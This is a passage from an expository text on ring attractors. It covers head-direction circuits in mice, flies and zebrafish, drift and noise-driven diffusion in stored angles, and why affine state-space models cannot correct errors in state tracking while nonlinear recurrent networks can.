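More recent recordings suggest that the stored angle is not simply the current heading. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, published in 2025, describes an internal direction signal that swings rhythmically between left and right. The paper also reports that the alternation continues in darkness, in unfamiliar surroundings and in sleep, which points to an internal origin.

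### Drift and reorientation in awake animals

An awake animal still receives turning signals, but researchers can remove the cues that tie its internal heading to the room. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* did this with blind mice, in which smell kept the preferred directions of head-direction cells stable. After the researchers destroyed the olfactory sensory neurons, the preferred directions became unstable. The ring was still intact, but the bump drifted independently of the true heading.

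Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023), in *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, moved a landmark instead. They imaged up to 255 thalamic cells at a time in three mice on a small platform inside a circular screen that showed only a vertical white stripe. After a baseline period, the stripe vanished for two minutes, then reappeared 90° away for two minutes, and the cycle repeated four times.

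When the stripe reappeared, the bump rotated to match it, passing through all the intermediate angles. No second bump appeared at the destination. Some of these rotations took more than 30 seconds. Total activity usually dropped during the rotation, and it dropped further when the rotation was fast. Ajabi and colleagues therefore argue that the system needs a second dimension, which they call network gain. Their account keeps the ring attractor as the mechanism but departs from a strictly one-dimensional ring. When they added gain to a standard attractor model, it could distinguish fast rotations from slow ones with 71% accuracy.

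In the dark, the bump drifted more than at baseline. After the first shift of the stripe, it tended to drift back towards its original alignment. This tendency was much stronger when the shifted stripe had been visible for 20 seconds rather than two minutes. Angles along the ring were therefore not neutral in this experiment. Ajabi and colleagues suggest that the cells kept their learned links to unchanged features of the surroundings, which would act like the weak landmark input in the previous section.

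In another test, the stripe circled the mouse at 1.5° or 3° per second for seven minutes. The bump followed it, and after the stripe disappeared, the bump kept turning in the same direction at a similar speed until it neared its original alignment. A purely visual response would have stopped when the stripe disappeared. Ajabi and colleagues reproduced the continued turning in a model network by letting vision recalibrate the turning signal, so that the network registered a turn even when there was none.

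Strong rotation can also disrupt the signal. Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022), in *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, rotated rats at different speeds. Under disorienting conditions, the thalamic cells kept firing but no longer favored a particular heading. This result alone does not count against a ring attractor, because a cell loses its preferred direction either if the bump breaks up or if an intact bump moves out of step with the head.

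The ring model also covers only turns in one plane. *Head direction cells use a head-referenced dual-axis updating rule in 3D space* (Williams, Street and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-axis update rule for animals that move in three dimensions.

### Moving the bump in a fly

In fruit flies, researchers can see the bump directly, because the fly's compass neurons send branches to a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman imaged these neurons in head-fixed flies walking on a floating foam ball. The fly's steps moved the picture on a surrounding screen. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* reports that five or six of the structure's 16 wedges were active together. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* reports that the bump persists in darkness and moves opposite to the body's turns. It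 therefore keeps pointing the same way relative to the world.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used a laser to create a new bump of activity in the compass neurons of tethered flying flies. These neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, so aiming the laser at part of the ellipsoid body activated the neurons there. As the new bump grew, the old one shrank and disappeared.

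The artificial bump remained after the laser was turned off. Its height settled at the level that a visual scene normally produces, while its position either stayed the same for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The circuit corrected the height and kept the angle, as the ring in the worked example does after a small push.

Kim and colleagues then tested other explanations. They tracked the bump's drift in complete darkness, where no current visual input could hold it in place. The bump moved gradually through neighbouring positions, whereas in a circuit with separate competing states it should sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away. They also stimulated two places at once. Enough laser power at the second place always suppressed the bump at the first, which suggests that the neurons inhibit one another.

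The same method gave clues about how the neurons are connected. The laser needed about the same power to make the bump jump 90° as 180°. In a ring with cosine-shaped weights, like the one in the previous section, a longer jump needs a stronger input. The fly data better fit a ring with excitation only between near neighbours and equal inhibition at all larger distances.

When the visual scene shifted suddenly, the bump in these flies usually slid to its new position if the shift was short and more often jumped if it was long. According to *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, the bump may also follow only partly, or become unstable, when vision and self-motion disagree, which suggests that the circuit does more than filter its input.

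When tethered flies flew in darkness, the bump persisted but seldom followed their turns, perhaps because the tether deprived them of normal feedback about rotation. These experiments therefore show that the circuit can hold an angle, but not that it can add up turns.

Evidence that the heading circuit adds up turns comes from walking flies. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) studied a second group of cells, the P-EN neurons, which are more active on one side of the brain during right turns and on the other during left turns. In ten flies walking in darkness, the difference in activity between the two sides correlated with turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65. Twelve neurons recorded individually fired an average of 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns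 the other way.

P-EN neurons send their output to the ellipsoid body slightly to one side of the compass neurons that drive them, clockwise for one group and counterclockwise for the other. Skaggs and colleagues had proposed this offset-ring arrangement for rats. Turner-Evans and colleagues also used a heat-sensitive mutation to block the output of the P-EN neurons, and found that the activity of the compass neurons depended on this output.

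Green and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a paper published the same day (abstract in Neuroscience News' *Neural Circuit That Rotates a Fly's Internal Compass Identified*). Without these shifting neurons, the heading signal no longer tracked the fly's heading properly in the dark. Stimulating them moved the signal by predictable amounts.

The wiring is consistent with these experiments. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, published in 2021, traced the connections in electron-microscope images. It confirmed that two types of P-EN neuron form loops with the compass neurons, and that each loop has a clockwise or counterclockwise shift. But activity in a physical ring of cells can have more than one dimension, and Khona and Fiete caution that the fly circuit may represent more than heading, since it may also help track position in two dimensions.

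### A ring of inhibitory neurons in zebrafish

Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found a comparable circuit in a vertebrate. They imaged 31 larvae that could move their tails but not their heads. In each larva, roughly 50 to 100 neurons in the hindbrain carried a single bump of activity, and the population's state stayed on a circle throughout the experiment, which lasted tens of minutes.

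When the fish tried to swim left or right, the bump moved by about 47°, similar to the turn a free fish makes with one swim. Between swims, the bump stayed in the same part of the network for tens of seconds. The fish's head was fixed, so its balance organs could not have signalled a turn. The bump also tracked the intended heading equally well with and without visual feedback. Petrucco and colleagues conclude that copies of the fish's motor commands probably move the bump.

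All of these neurons are inhibitory. Petrucco and colleagues traced them in electron-microscope images and found that they inhibit one another in an orderly pattern in a structure below the cell bodies. They can still form a ring attractor, because a neuron can help keep its neighbours active by silencing the cells that inhibit them. At half its height, the bump is about 167° wide, compared with 90° in the fly. The two animals seem to use the same principle with different connections.

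### Stored eye positions and remembered targets

The best evidence for a line attractor comes from the network that holds the eyes still. Khona and Fiete describe how a brief command to move the eyes shifts these neurons to a new steady firing rate, which persists even in the dark. A brief current into one neuron has no lasting effect, so the network must hold the position. Drugs that weaken the connections between the neurons make the stored position decay faster. Training with a moving visual surround, which makes the eye seem to slip, can strengthen or weaken the feedback between the neurons. This suggests that the brain uses visual errors to keep the feedback close to the exact strength that a line attractor requires.

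Brains may also acquire a ring through training. In experiments that Khona and Fiete review, monkeys learned to remember one of several targets arranged in a circle. While they held the target in memory, a bump of activity in the prefrontal cortex marked its direction. The bump drifted at random but kept much the same shape, and the drift predicted the monkeys' errors. Because the monkeys needed extensive training, Khona and Fiete expect that this ring, unlike the head-direction ring, might not survive training on other tasks.

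### Could the ring come from somewhere else?

The main objection to this evidence is that neurons can trace a ring because they share an input, or because a feedforward circuit passes them a heading that other neurons have computed. The second possibility is harder to exclude because cells that merely copy a ring attractor elsewhere in the brain will show the same ring in sleep and darkness.

The table compares three explanations for a ring in a group of recorded cells.

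| Observation | Driven by the senses | Copying a ring attractor elsewhere | Part of the ring attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of activity in waking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activity returns after a push away from the ring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same ring in sleep | No | Yes | Yes |
| A push along the ring lasts after the stimulation ends | No | No | Yes |

The sleep recordings in mice are strong evidence that the ring does not come from the senses. The experiments with blind mice and with darkness are weaker evidence, because the balance organs still work in both. None of these recordings shows which cells generate the ring. In the 2015 recordings, thalamic activity predicted postsubicular firing better than the reverse, and probable direct connections were about 13 times as common from thalamus to postsubiculum as in the other direction. The postsubiculum may therefore get much of its signal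 from the thalamus. The thalamus could in turn get the ring from a region further upstream, or generate it together with other regions.

Khona and Fiete propose the test in the last row. If cells only copy the angle from a ring elsewhere, pushing them doesn't affect that ring, and it restores their old angle as soon as the push ends. In Kim and colleagues' flies, the bump did not return to its old angle, so the compass neurons must influence the circuit that stores the angle. They need not store it alone, since the P-EN neurons and others belong to the same loops.

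A lasting change also does not prove that the stimulated cells hold the angle, because stimulating the shifting neurons, whose role is to update the bump, moves it too. In the fly, imaging helps to separate these roles by showing that the artificial bump persisted in the neurons the laser had activated.

The evidence for a ring attractor is suggestive but inconclusive for orientation-tuned cells in the visual cortex, for which Ben-Yishai and colleagues proposed their ring model. These cells respond to edges at particular tilts, and even in sleep their activity resembles the patterns that such edges evoke. Khona and Fiete still favour a mainly feedforward explanation. Vision has to follow a changing scene quickly, whereas moving a bump around a ring attractor is slow and needs strong input. The cells also respond later to illusory edges than to real ones, which suggests that the illusory signal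 arrives from higher areas.

To show that another network contains a ring attractor, researchers would need evidence like that from Kim and colleagues' flies. A push must change the angle the network stores, the change must last after the push ends, and the network must be unable to read the old angle from its input again.

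## Why a stored angle drifts, and what counts as continuous

A ring attractor holds an angle indefinitely only if its weights are perfectly symmetric and its neurons are free of noise. Real brains meet neither condition, and nothing pulls the bump of activity back to its original angle once it shifts around the ring. Uneven weights cause drift by pushing the stored angle in a consistent direction, while random firing causes diffusion by pushing it back and forth.

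### How a small flaw breaks the ring

Take the ring from the worked example, with J₁ = 4 and J₀ = −2, and make its connections slightly uneven. Neurons near 0° and 180° now send signals 1% stronger than average, and neurons near 90° and 270° send signals 1% weaker. More precisely, the neuron with preferred direction φ multiplies its output by 1 + δ cos 2φ, where δ = 0.01. For small δ, the position ψ of the bump then changes as

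dψ/dt = −(δ/2τ) sin 2ψ.

The bump can now rest only at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. It returns to 0° or 180° if pushed slightly away from either, but any push away from 90° or 270° grows. From every other heading, it slides towards 0° or 180°, at up to 0.5 radians (about 29°) per second when τ = 10 milliseconds.

Other flaws produce different numbers of stable points. A simple general form is

dψ/dt = −ε sin(kψ),

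where ε is the top speed of the drift and k is the number of stable points. They lie 360°/k apart, with an unstable point halfway between each pair. The equation has an exact solution, in which tan(kψ/2) shrinks in proportion to e^(−kεt). The time needed to slide from ψ₀ to ψ₁ is therefore

t = (1/kε) ln[tan(kψ₀/2) / tan(kψ₁/2)],

with ε in radians per second. For the 1% flaw, a bump at 40° reaches 10° in 1.6 seconds. If the flaw were only 0.01%, ε would be 0.29° per second and the same slide would take 156 seconds. But in the long run both rings can store only two headings.

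Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. A uniform 10% increase in J₁ leaves a large ring intact, but almost any uneven change, however small, replaces the unbroken loop of steady states with a few isolated ones. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes an example with k = 1. Earlier researchers had found a circle of very slow states in a network trained on a memory task and called it a ring attractor. The paper's closer analysis found one stable point, one unstable point and two paths leading from the unstable point to the stable one.

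### How noise moves the bump

Even with perfect weights, the bump would diffuse. Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, calculated how fast a continuous attractor loses its stored value when its neurons fire at random times. Each spike pulls the bump slightly towards the preferred direction of the neuron that fired. The pulls from the two flanks cancel on average, but at any moment one flank may have fired a few more spikes than the other. The bump stays displaced, so its position follows a random walk.

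The variance of the error grows as 2Dt, where D is the diffusion coefficient. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of time, and takes four times as long to double. To find D, Burak and Fiete add up the effects of all the neurons:

2D = Σ vᵢ² rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i and vᵢ is the distance that one of its spikes moves the bump. Doubling the number of neurons halves each vᵢ, which cuts its square to a quarter. There are twice as many spikes, so D falls by half.

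For the bump in the worked example, the sum comes to

2D = 16 / (3π τ² R N),

where N is the number of neurons and R is the firing rate at the centre of the bump. Suppose the ring has 1,000 neurons, a peak rate of 50 spikes per second and slow synapses, with τ = 100 milliseconds. One spike from a neuron 45° from the centre then moves the bump by only about 0.03°, but the network fires some 16,000 spikes per second. The variance grows by 11 square degrees per second, so the typical error is 3.3° after one second and 10° after nine.

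After those nine seconds, the stored heading would be within 10° of the true one in about two thirds of trials. To be within 10° in 95% of trials, the animal would have to use the heading within 2.3 seconds. With 10,000 neurons, the two times would be 90 and 23 seconds. With fast synapses (τ = 10 milliseconds), all these times would be 100 times shorter.

Adjusting the weights can cancel systematic drift, but Burak and Fiete show that it cannot remove random diffusion. They also prove that the variance diffusion adds during one time constant is at least as large as the variance of the best possible estimate of the angle from all the spikes fired in that time. A network whose spikes specify the angle only roughly must therefore also lose it quickly.

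*Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* found in simulations that plausible networks with variable spiking could track position for at most about 1 to 10 minutes, or 10 to 100 metres of walking. *Interareal coupling reduces encoding variability in multi-area models of spatial working memory* reports that people's errors in remembering locations grow linearly with time, which fits diffusion.

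### What remains of a broken ring

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* explains why brain recordings can closely resemble a continuous attractor even if almost any flaw destroys one. Ábel Ságodi and colleagues disturbed several published models of ring attractors and looked at what was left. In a six-neuron model of the fly compass, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, half of them stable. In every model, the fixed points and the paths between them still formed a closed loop that attracted nearby states.

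The loop survives because the eigenvalues for the bump's shape stay negative after a small change in the weights. In the worked example, a disturbance to the shape decays at a rate of at least 0.57 per τ, which a slight change may turn into 0.56 or 0.58. The eigenvalue along the ring is 0, so almost any change makes it positive or negative. The state therefore still returns quickly to a loop close to the old one, then moves slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues call this loop a slow manifold. Its survival follows from a theorem by the mathematician Neil Fenichel, which applies when the change is small enough and the pull towards the original ring is strong enough.

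The theorem also allows only two outcomes on the loop. The state circulates in a limit cycle if the leftover flow is nonzero everywhere. Otherwise, stable and unstable points alternate around the loop, as in the equation with sin(kψ).

The speed of this flow sets a limit on the memory error. Averaged over all starting points, the distance between the stored value and the original after time t is at most

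t × (top speed of the flow along the loop).

The average error can't exceed 2.9° after 10 seconds with the 0.01% flaw, or 29° after one second with the 1% flaw. Over long times this limit is too loose to be useful, because the state settles at a stable point and stops moving. The error then depends on how far apart the stable points are.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if a loop attracts nearby states quickly and its leftover flow is slow, a change no larger than the top speed of that flow would turn it into an exact continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far a system is from the ideal. A flow that takes 1,000 seconds to have any effect makes no practical difference to a memory that has to last tens of seconds.

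Whether a system counts as continuous depends on how long it must hold a value and how accurately. Experiments can only put an upper limit on drift. If researchers can measure a heading to within 5° and see no drift over 10 seconds, they can conclude only that the drift is slower than about 0.5° per second. The artificial bump in Kim and colleagues' flies stayed in place for several seconds, which showed that the ring was close to continuous on that timescale.

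### A ring made of a few neurons

The ring equation describes infinitely many neurons, but the fly's compass has only 8 to 16 groups of neurons with distinct preferred directions. Theorists expected such a small ring to have a separate stable point for each group. The bump would then drift to one of these points whenever the fly stood still, fail to follow slow turns, and move unevenly during fast ones.

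In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for these signs in ten flies walking on a ball in darkness. They compared the bump's position at the start and end of each pause and found no tendency for it to collect at 8 or 16 preferred headings. Most drifts were close to zero. The bump's speed during turns did not clearly depend on its position either. The flies varied considerably in how accurately they tracked their turns, so the result shows what the circuit can do at its best.

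To explain how a small circuit could do this, Noorman and colleagues studied the ring equation with N neurons instead of infinitely many. They found that N − 3 values of J₁ make the ring perfectly continuous. For six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4. The smallest ring that works with cosine-shaped weights has four neurons.

The six-neuron ring with J₁ = 4 shows how this is possible. Let the bump be near 0°, so that the neurons at −60°, 0° and 60° are active. To rotate the bump, the input to one outer neuron must rise while the input to the other falls. The connections return such a change multiplied by

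(J₁/6) · [sin²(−60°) + sin²(0°) + sin²(60°)] = (4/6) · 1.5 = 1,

which exactly offsets the leak. As long as the same three neurons are active, the equations are linear and this factor stays the same, so the three neurons form a short line attractor. When the bump reaches 30°, the neuron at −60° falls silent just as the neuron at 120° becomes active. The next three neurons take over, and six such segments join up into a ring.

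With J₁ = 3, the segments no longer fit together. The feedback factor is 0.75 when three neurons are active and 1.25 when four are. The bump therefore settles at six stable headings, which three neurons can hold, and moves away from the six unstable headings between them, which need four. For τ = 100 milliseconds, Noorman and colleagues' formulas give an average drift of 24° per second from an unstable heading to a stable one. The bump gets stuck during turns slower than about 37° per second. At 75° per second it completes the circle, but it moves three times as fast at some headings as at others.

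If J₁ is 3.96 instead, only 1% below its ideal value, the bump follows any turn faster than about 3° per second. Around a given ideal value, the acceptable range of J₁ widens in proportion to the number of neurons, and so does the resistance to noise. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* includes a simulation of a network whose edges did not join up. Its activity pattern stayed still whenever the rat moved slower than about 10 centimetres per second, and a larger network reduced the problem.

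It is unclear whether real flies rely on such exact tuning. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained model networks on the measured wiring of four flies. Training adjusted only properties that the wiring does not determine, such as how strongly each neuron responds. The successful networks held a heading for 40 steps with an error of 0.3° to 1.6°, and most met the paper's criteria for a ring attractor. Strengthening or weakening every connection by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°, and a 2% change raised it to between 20° and 51°.

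Uniform changes harm these networks because the real wiring is irregular, and the trained values must compensate for it precisely. The networks even failed on a second version of the same fly's wiring, which included weak connections that a filter had removed from the first. Yet in imaging data that Yad and Nabila examined, the real compass drifted only gradually in darkness. Living flies may therefore have a way to keep the ring tuned that the models lack. Noorman and colleagues mention two proposed mechanisms. Neurons could rescale their connections to keep their activity near a set level, or recent activity could temporarily strengthen the connections that support the current bump.

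### What trained networks learn

Researchers can also train a recurrent network to remember an angle and then examine what it has learned. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (Cueva, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. Its network had 100 units with random initial connections. It received the initial heading at the start of each trial, and then only the turning speed, for 500 steps representing 12.5 seconds.

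Training produced the same pattern of weights that theorists had designed by hand. Compass units excited others with similar preferred directions and inhibited those with opposite ones. When the researchers cut all connections from the compass units, the bump disappeared, and when they restored the connections, a bump formed again without any input. Cutting the connections from both groups of shifters left a stable bump among the compass units. These tests show that the compass units sustain the bump, but not whether it could stay at every heading for much longer than the training trials.

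Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of several designs and sizes, adding noise during training. Some networks learned to add up turning speeds, and others learned to remember a target on a circle. In the networks that performed well, the memory lay on a slow, attracting loop. Most often the loop contained alternating stable and unstable points. Less often, the state kept circulating in limit cycles.

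Networks trained on 256-step turns remembered an angle well for that long, with errors within the limit set by the speed of the flow. Over longer periods, networks that had performed equally well could have very different errors. The final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, because a network with more stable headings has one closer to any starting angle. A short test therefore cannot distinguish a network with many stable headings from one with few if both drift slowly.

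Networks that store ordinary numbers instead of angles behave similarly. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks to remember two numbers and report their sum. The networks developed approximate line attractors covering all sums from 0 to 2. The stored value still moved along the line, but too slowly to matter during the task.

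Some network designs come closer to a continuous ring than others. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, tested a mechanism common in the cerebral cortex. In divisive normalization, a neuron's input is divided by a weighted sum of other neurons' activity. If R is the activity of the main neurons and G that of an inhibitory pool, their equations without noise are

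τ_R dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I) / (η + G)

τ_G dG/dt = −G + W f(R).

The function f converts a neuron's state into a firing rate, J and W are learned weights, I is the input, and η keeps the divisor above zero. When activity rises, G also rises and reduces the feedback, with little change in the neurons' relative activity.

Gu and colleagues compared this network with GRUs and LSTMs, two standard recurrent networks that use learned gates to control what they keep. The GRUs and LSTMs mostly developed alternating stable and unstable points when trained to add up turns, and they failed to learn the task of remembering a target. The network with division learned this task, and nearly all the fixed points on its loop were close to neutral. The top speed of the leftover flow was only about 0.001 to 0.0001 in the network's own units.

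Its advantage was less clear when the angle had to change. On the turning task, its loop had neutral points, limit cycles and unstable points, and the unstable points often outnumbered the stable ones. Stable and unstable points should alternate on a single loop, so the analysis may have classed some very weakly stable points as neutral. Gu and colleagues also replaced division with subtraction. The altered network could still hold a fixed angle, but its ring broke into separate points when the input varied over time.

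### Precision or robustness

A ring with a few stable points loses intermediate values, but it also corrects errors. In the 1,000-neuron ring, diffusion adds 11 square degrees of variance per second. Suppose a flaw gives this ring k evenly spaced stable points, and small deviations from them shrink at a rate of kε = 1 per second. The variance within a basin then levels off at D/(kε), a typical error of 2.4°.

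However, a ring with k stable points moves every heading to the nearest one. For headings spread evenly around the circle, the typical error from this rounding is 104°/k, or 17° for six points and 8.7° for twelve. The continuous ring starts with no error, but its typical error exceeds that of the six-point ring after about 27 seconds and that of the twelve-point ring after about 7 seconds.

Adding stable points reduces the rounding error but makes it easier for noise to push the state into the wrong basin. At the same rate of correction, this would happen about once in three hours with 12 points and roughly every half-minute with 24, and much of the protection against diffusion would be gone. If the value has only a few possible settings, as a weekday does, the stable points can match them and rounding adds no error.

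Training with noise can also make a network less accurate on its original wiring but less sensitive to a cut in its weights. When Yad and Nabila trained their fly networks with increasing amounts of noise, the typical error on the original wiring rose from 0.6° to 21°. After a 5% cut in all weights, however, the error was 22° in the networks trained with the most noise and 67° in those trained without any.

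Another way to limit errors is to correct the state from outside the update rule. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimalistic Representation Model for Head Direction System*, trained a model to turn a heading by small steps. Its errors grew over 20 steps because nothing in the update returned the state to the learned ring. They then added a correction that replaced the state with the learned heading pattern that best matched it. The corrected model followed the true heading almost perfectly for 50 steps. If such a correction allowed only 100 headings, 3.6° apart, it would erase any single turn smaller than 1.8°.

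Human and monkey memory seems to combine both kinds of behaviour. *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory* (2019) found that remembered visual values diffuse at random and drift towards a few stable ones. Diffusion has less effect near the stable values, as it would in a ring with separate basins. But *Attractor dynamics with activity-dependent plasticity capture human working memory across time scales* (2023) found that a fixed set of basins could not explain people's answers after both short and long delays. Even after the drift had levelled off, the answers contained more information about the original value than such a model allowed. The model fitted the data once each memory could form its own small basin during the delay, which slowed its drift towards the permanent ones.

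## Recurrent networks that turn a state but cannot correct it

A count modulo k has only k correct positions on the circle, whereas a heading can take any angle. The simplest counter stores the count as a complex number z of length 1. It starts at z = 1 and multiplies z by e^(2πi/k) at each input, which turns z by 1/k of a circle. After k inputs, z is back at 1. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) uses this one-number recurrence to prove that a single layer of a linear recurrent network can count modulo k.

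### Counting to seven by hand

For k = 7, each input turns z by 51.4°. Suppose a single error pushes z 10° too far just after the third input. The last column of the table shows a second counter that receives the same push but rounds its angle to the nearest of the seven positions after every step.

| Inputs so far | Without the error | With a 10° error | With the error and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
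| 2 | 102.9° | 102.9° | 102.9° |
| 3 | 154.3° | 164.3° | 154.3° |
| 4 | 205.7° | 215.7° | 205.7° |
| 7 | 0° | 10° | 0° |
| 700 | 0° | 10° | 0° |

The multiplication rotates any error along with the state. If z is off by ε, the next value is off by e^(2πi/7) · ε, so the error stays the same size. Rounding removes the error immediately.

A 10° error does no harm by itself, because picking the nearest position gives the correct count for any error up to 25.7°. But errors add up in the plain counter, so three 10° pushes in the same direction make its count wrong. If every step turned z 0.1° too far, the plain counter would be wrong from the 258th input on. The rounded counter removes such errors and fails only when a single push exceeds 25.7°.

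Mohri's *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes a counter made of a list of k numbers, with a 1 at the current count and 0 everywhere else. Each input moves every entry one place along, and the last entry goes to the front. Mohri proves that this counter is exact for input sequences of any length, but the proof assumes exact transitions. A stray 0.1 in the list would circulate forever, just like the 10° error.

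### Why an affine network cannot correct the count

Both counters are affine recurrences. In such a network, each input x selects a matrix A(x) and a vector b(x), and the state h changes according to

h(t) = A(x) h(t−1) + b(x).

Two affine steps in a row make another affine step, since A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂). A computer can therefore process a long sequence quickly by combining its steps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, instead of working through them one at a time. This speed is a main attraction of state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba and competes with transformers.

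It also limits what the networks can correct. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that if an affine network returns every symbolic state exactly to itself, it cannot shrink errors in the directions that separate those states. A symbolic state is the value the network should be tracking, such as a count of 3. For the count modulo seven, the proof goes as follows:

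1. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves the count unchanged, such as seven single steps. The combined effect on the state is affine, so we can write it as F(h) = Ah + b.
2. Let c₀ to c₆ be the vectors that represent the seven counts. The network returns each of them to itself, so Acᵢ + b = cᵢ.
3. Subtract this equation for one count from the same equation for another. The vector b cancels, which leaves A(cᵢ − cⱼ) = cᵢ − cⱼ.
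4. The matrix A therefore leaves all differences between counts unchanged. Because A is linear, it also leaves unchanged any error δ that is a combination of such differences.
5. If the network starts at cᵢ + δ, it ends at Acᵢ + Aδ + b = cᵢ + δ. The error is exactly what it was.

The seven points lie on a circle, so their differences span the whole plane of that circle. The network must leave every error in this plane unchanged, including errors in the distance from the centre. It can still shrink errors perpendicular to the plane, but those don't turn one count into another.

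A network might use several vectors for the same count and switch between them. Chung and colleagues show that the argument then applies to the average vector for each count, as long as these averages differ.

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* by asking what such networks can represent. They study single-layer networks that multiply each coordinate of the state by its own complex number. If an input makes a coordinate shrink, grow or drift steadily, that coordinate is useless for this kind of tracking, and a constant can replace it. This leaves only coordinates that rotate without changing size.

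Trained networks are never exactly affine counters with perfect transitions. Each return to the same count adds a small error, and Chung and colleagues show that the total error in the separating directions is the initial error plus the sum of these added errors. If the added errors mostly point the same way, the total grows in proportion to time. Making the whole update contract slightly would limit this growth, but it would also bring the seven counts closer together.

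### How a nonlinear update escapes

The theorem depends on A being the same at every state. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian can differ from state to state, so the network can shrink errors around each count without shrinking the distances between counts.

A network with two states and one variable is enough to show this. A straight-line update that returns both 0.9575 and −0.9575 to themselves can only be x → x, which corrects nothing. The curved update

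x → tanh(2x)

also returns both values to themselves, but its slope there is only 0.17. If the state starts 0.1 too close to zero, its error falls to 0.02 after one step and 0.0035 after two. At x = 0 the slope is 2, so errors grow there, and this point forms the border between the two basins. The update does the same job as rounding, without an explicit rounding step.

Not every nonlinearity works. Chung and colleagues trained networks to track the order of three objects, varying only the function applied to the state. Five functions that act on single entries or pairs of entries, including tanh and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), succeeded up to the longest test. Two that rescale the whole vector failed. They suggest, as an intuition and not a proof, that rescaling changes all the separating directions by nearly the same factor, so it cannot single out an error.

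### What trained networks do

Chung and colleagues compared eleven affine networks with two whose updates depend on the state. Each network had to give the running result after every input on three tasks. Parity is a count modulo 2, and C₆ is a running sum modulo 6. S₃ is the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, and it is the only task in which the sequence of the inputs matters.

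Training began with sequences of two inputs and increased to sequences of 60. The researchers then tested the networks on 2,000 new sequences at each length from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100. The table gives the greatest length at which the best version of each network was still at least 90% accurate, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the network did not complete training, and 60 means it passed none of the longer tests.

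| Network | Update | Parity | C₆ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | Affine | 1000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1000 / 1000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1000 / 1000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | Affine | 1000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1000 |
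| State-gated RNN and tanh RNN (same results) | State-dependent | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |

The two state-dependent networks passed every test with all three random starting points. No affine network got past 400 on C₆. A transformer trained the same way never got past 60 on any task.

Some of the affine failures have a different cause. Mamba multiplies its state by factors between 0 and 1, so one layer cannot flip a sign or represent parity exactly. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a single layer of the type they study can track only values for which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, which rules out S₃. AUSSM on C₆ is a fairer test of error correction, because AUSSM can represent a sum modulo 6 exactly. It updates its state by pure rotations, like the complex-number counter, but it still lasted only 200 steps.

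One exception is parity, on which seven of the eleven affine networks reached 1,000 steps with at least one of the two depths. Parity tolerates unusually large errors because its two states are on opposite sides of the circle, so the count remains readable up to an error of 90°, against 30° for C₆. When the state flips from even to odd, an error δ becomes −δ, and at the next flip it becomes δ again. The error never shrinks, but it may not grow large enough to matter within 1,000 steps.

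The other exception is the two-layer Token-gated RNN, which reached 1,000 on S₃. Its gate depends on the input but not on the state, so its update is still affine. The score of 1,000 was the best of many runs. With the same settings, the network averaged 467 over three random starting points, with a standard deviation of 462. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets no limit on how long a network with small enough errors can last.

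State dependence doesn't guarantee success either. A tanh network with a recurrent matrix of only rank 2 failed to learn C₆ with one layer but reached 1,000 with two.

### What happens to an added error

To test correction directly, Chung and colleagues added a little random noise to the state of single-layer networks at step 20 of the S₃ task and compared each run with an undisturbed run on the same inputs. The difference shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps in the tanh and State-gated networks, but about half of it remained at step 100 in Negative Mamba.

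Mamba reduced the difference to about a quarter of its initial size by step 60, but its update shrinks everything in the state, including information about earlier inputs, so it does not correct errors selectively. In the Token-gated RNN, the difference had grown about 400 billion-fold by step 500, yet the network still passed the test at that length. The distances between its symbolic states had also grown, so the size of an error alone does not determine whether a state is readable.

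Chung and colleagues therefore measured the ratio

q = spread / separation.

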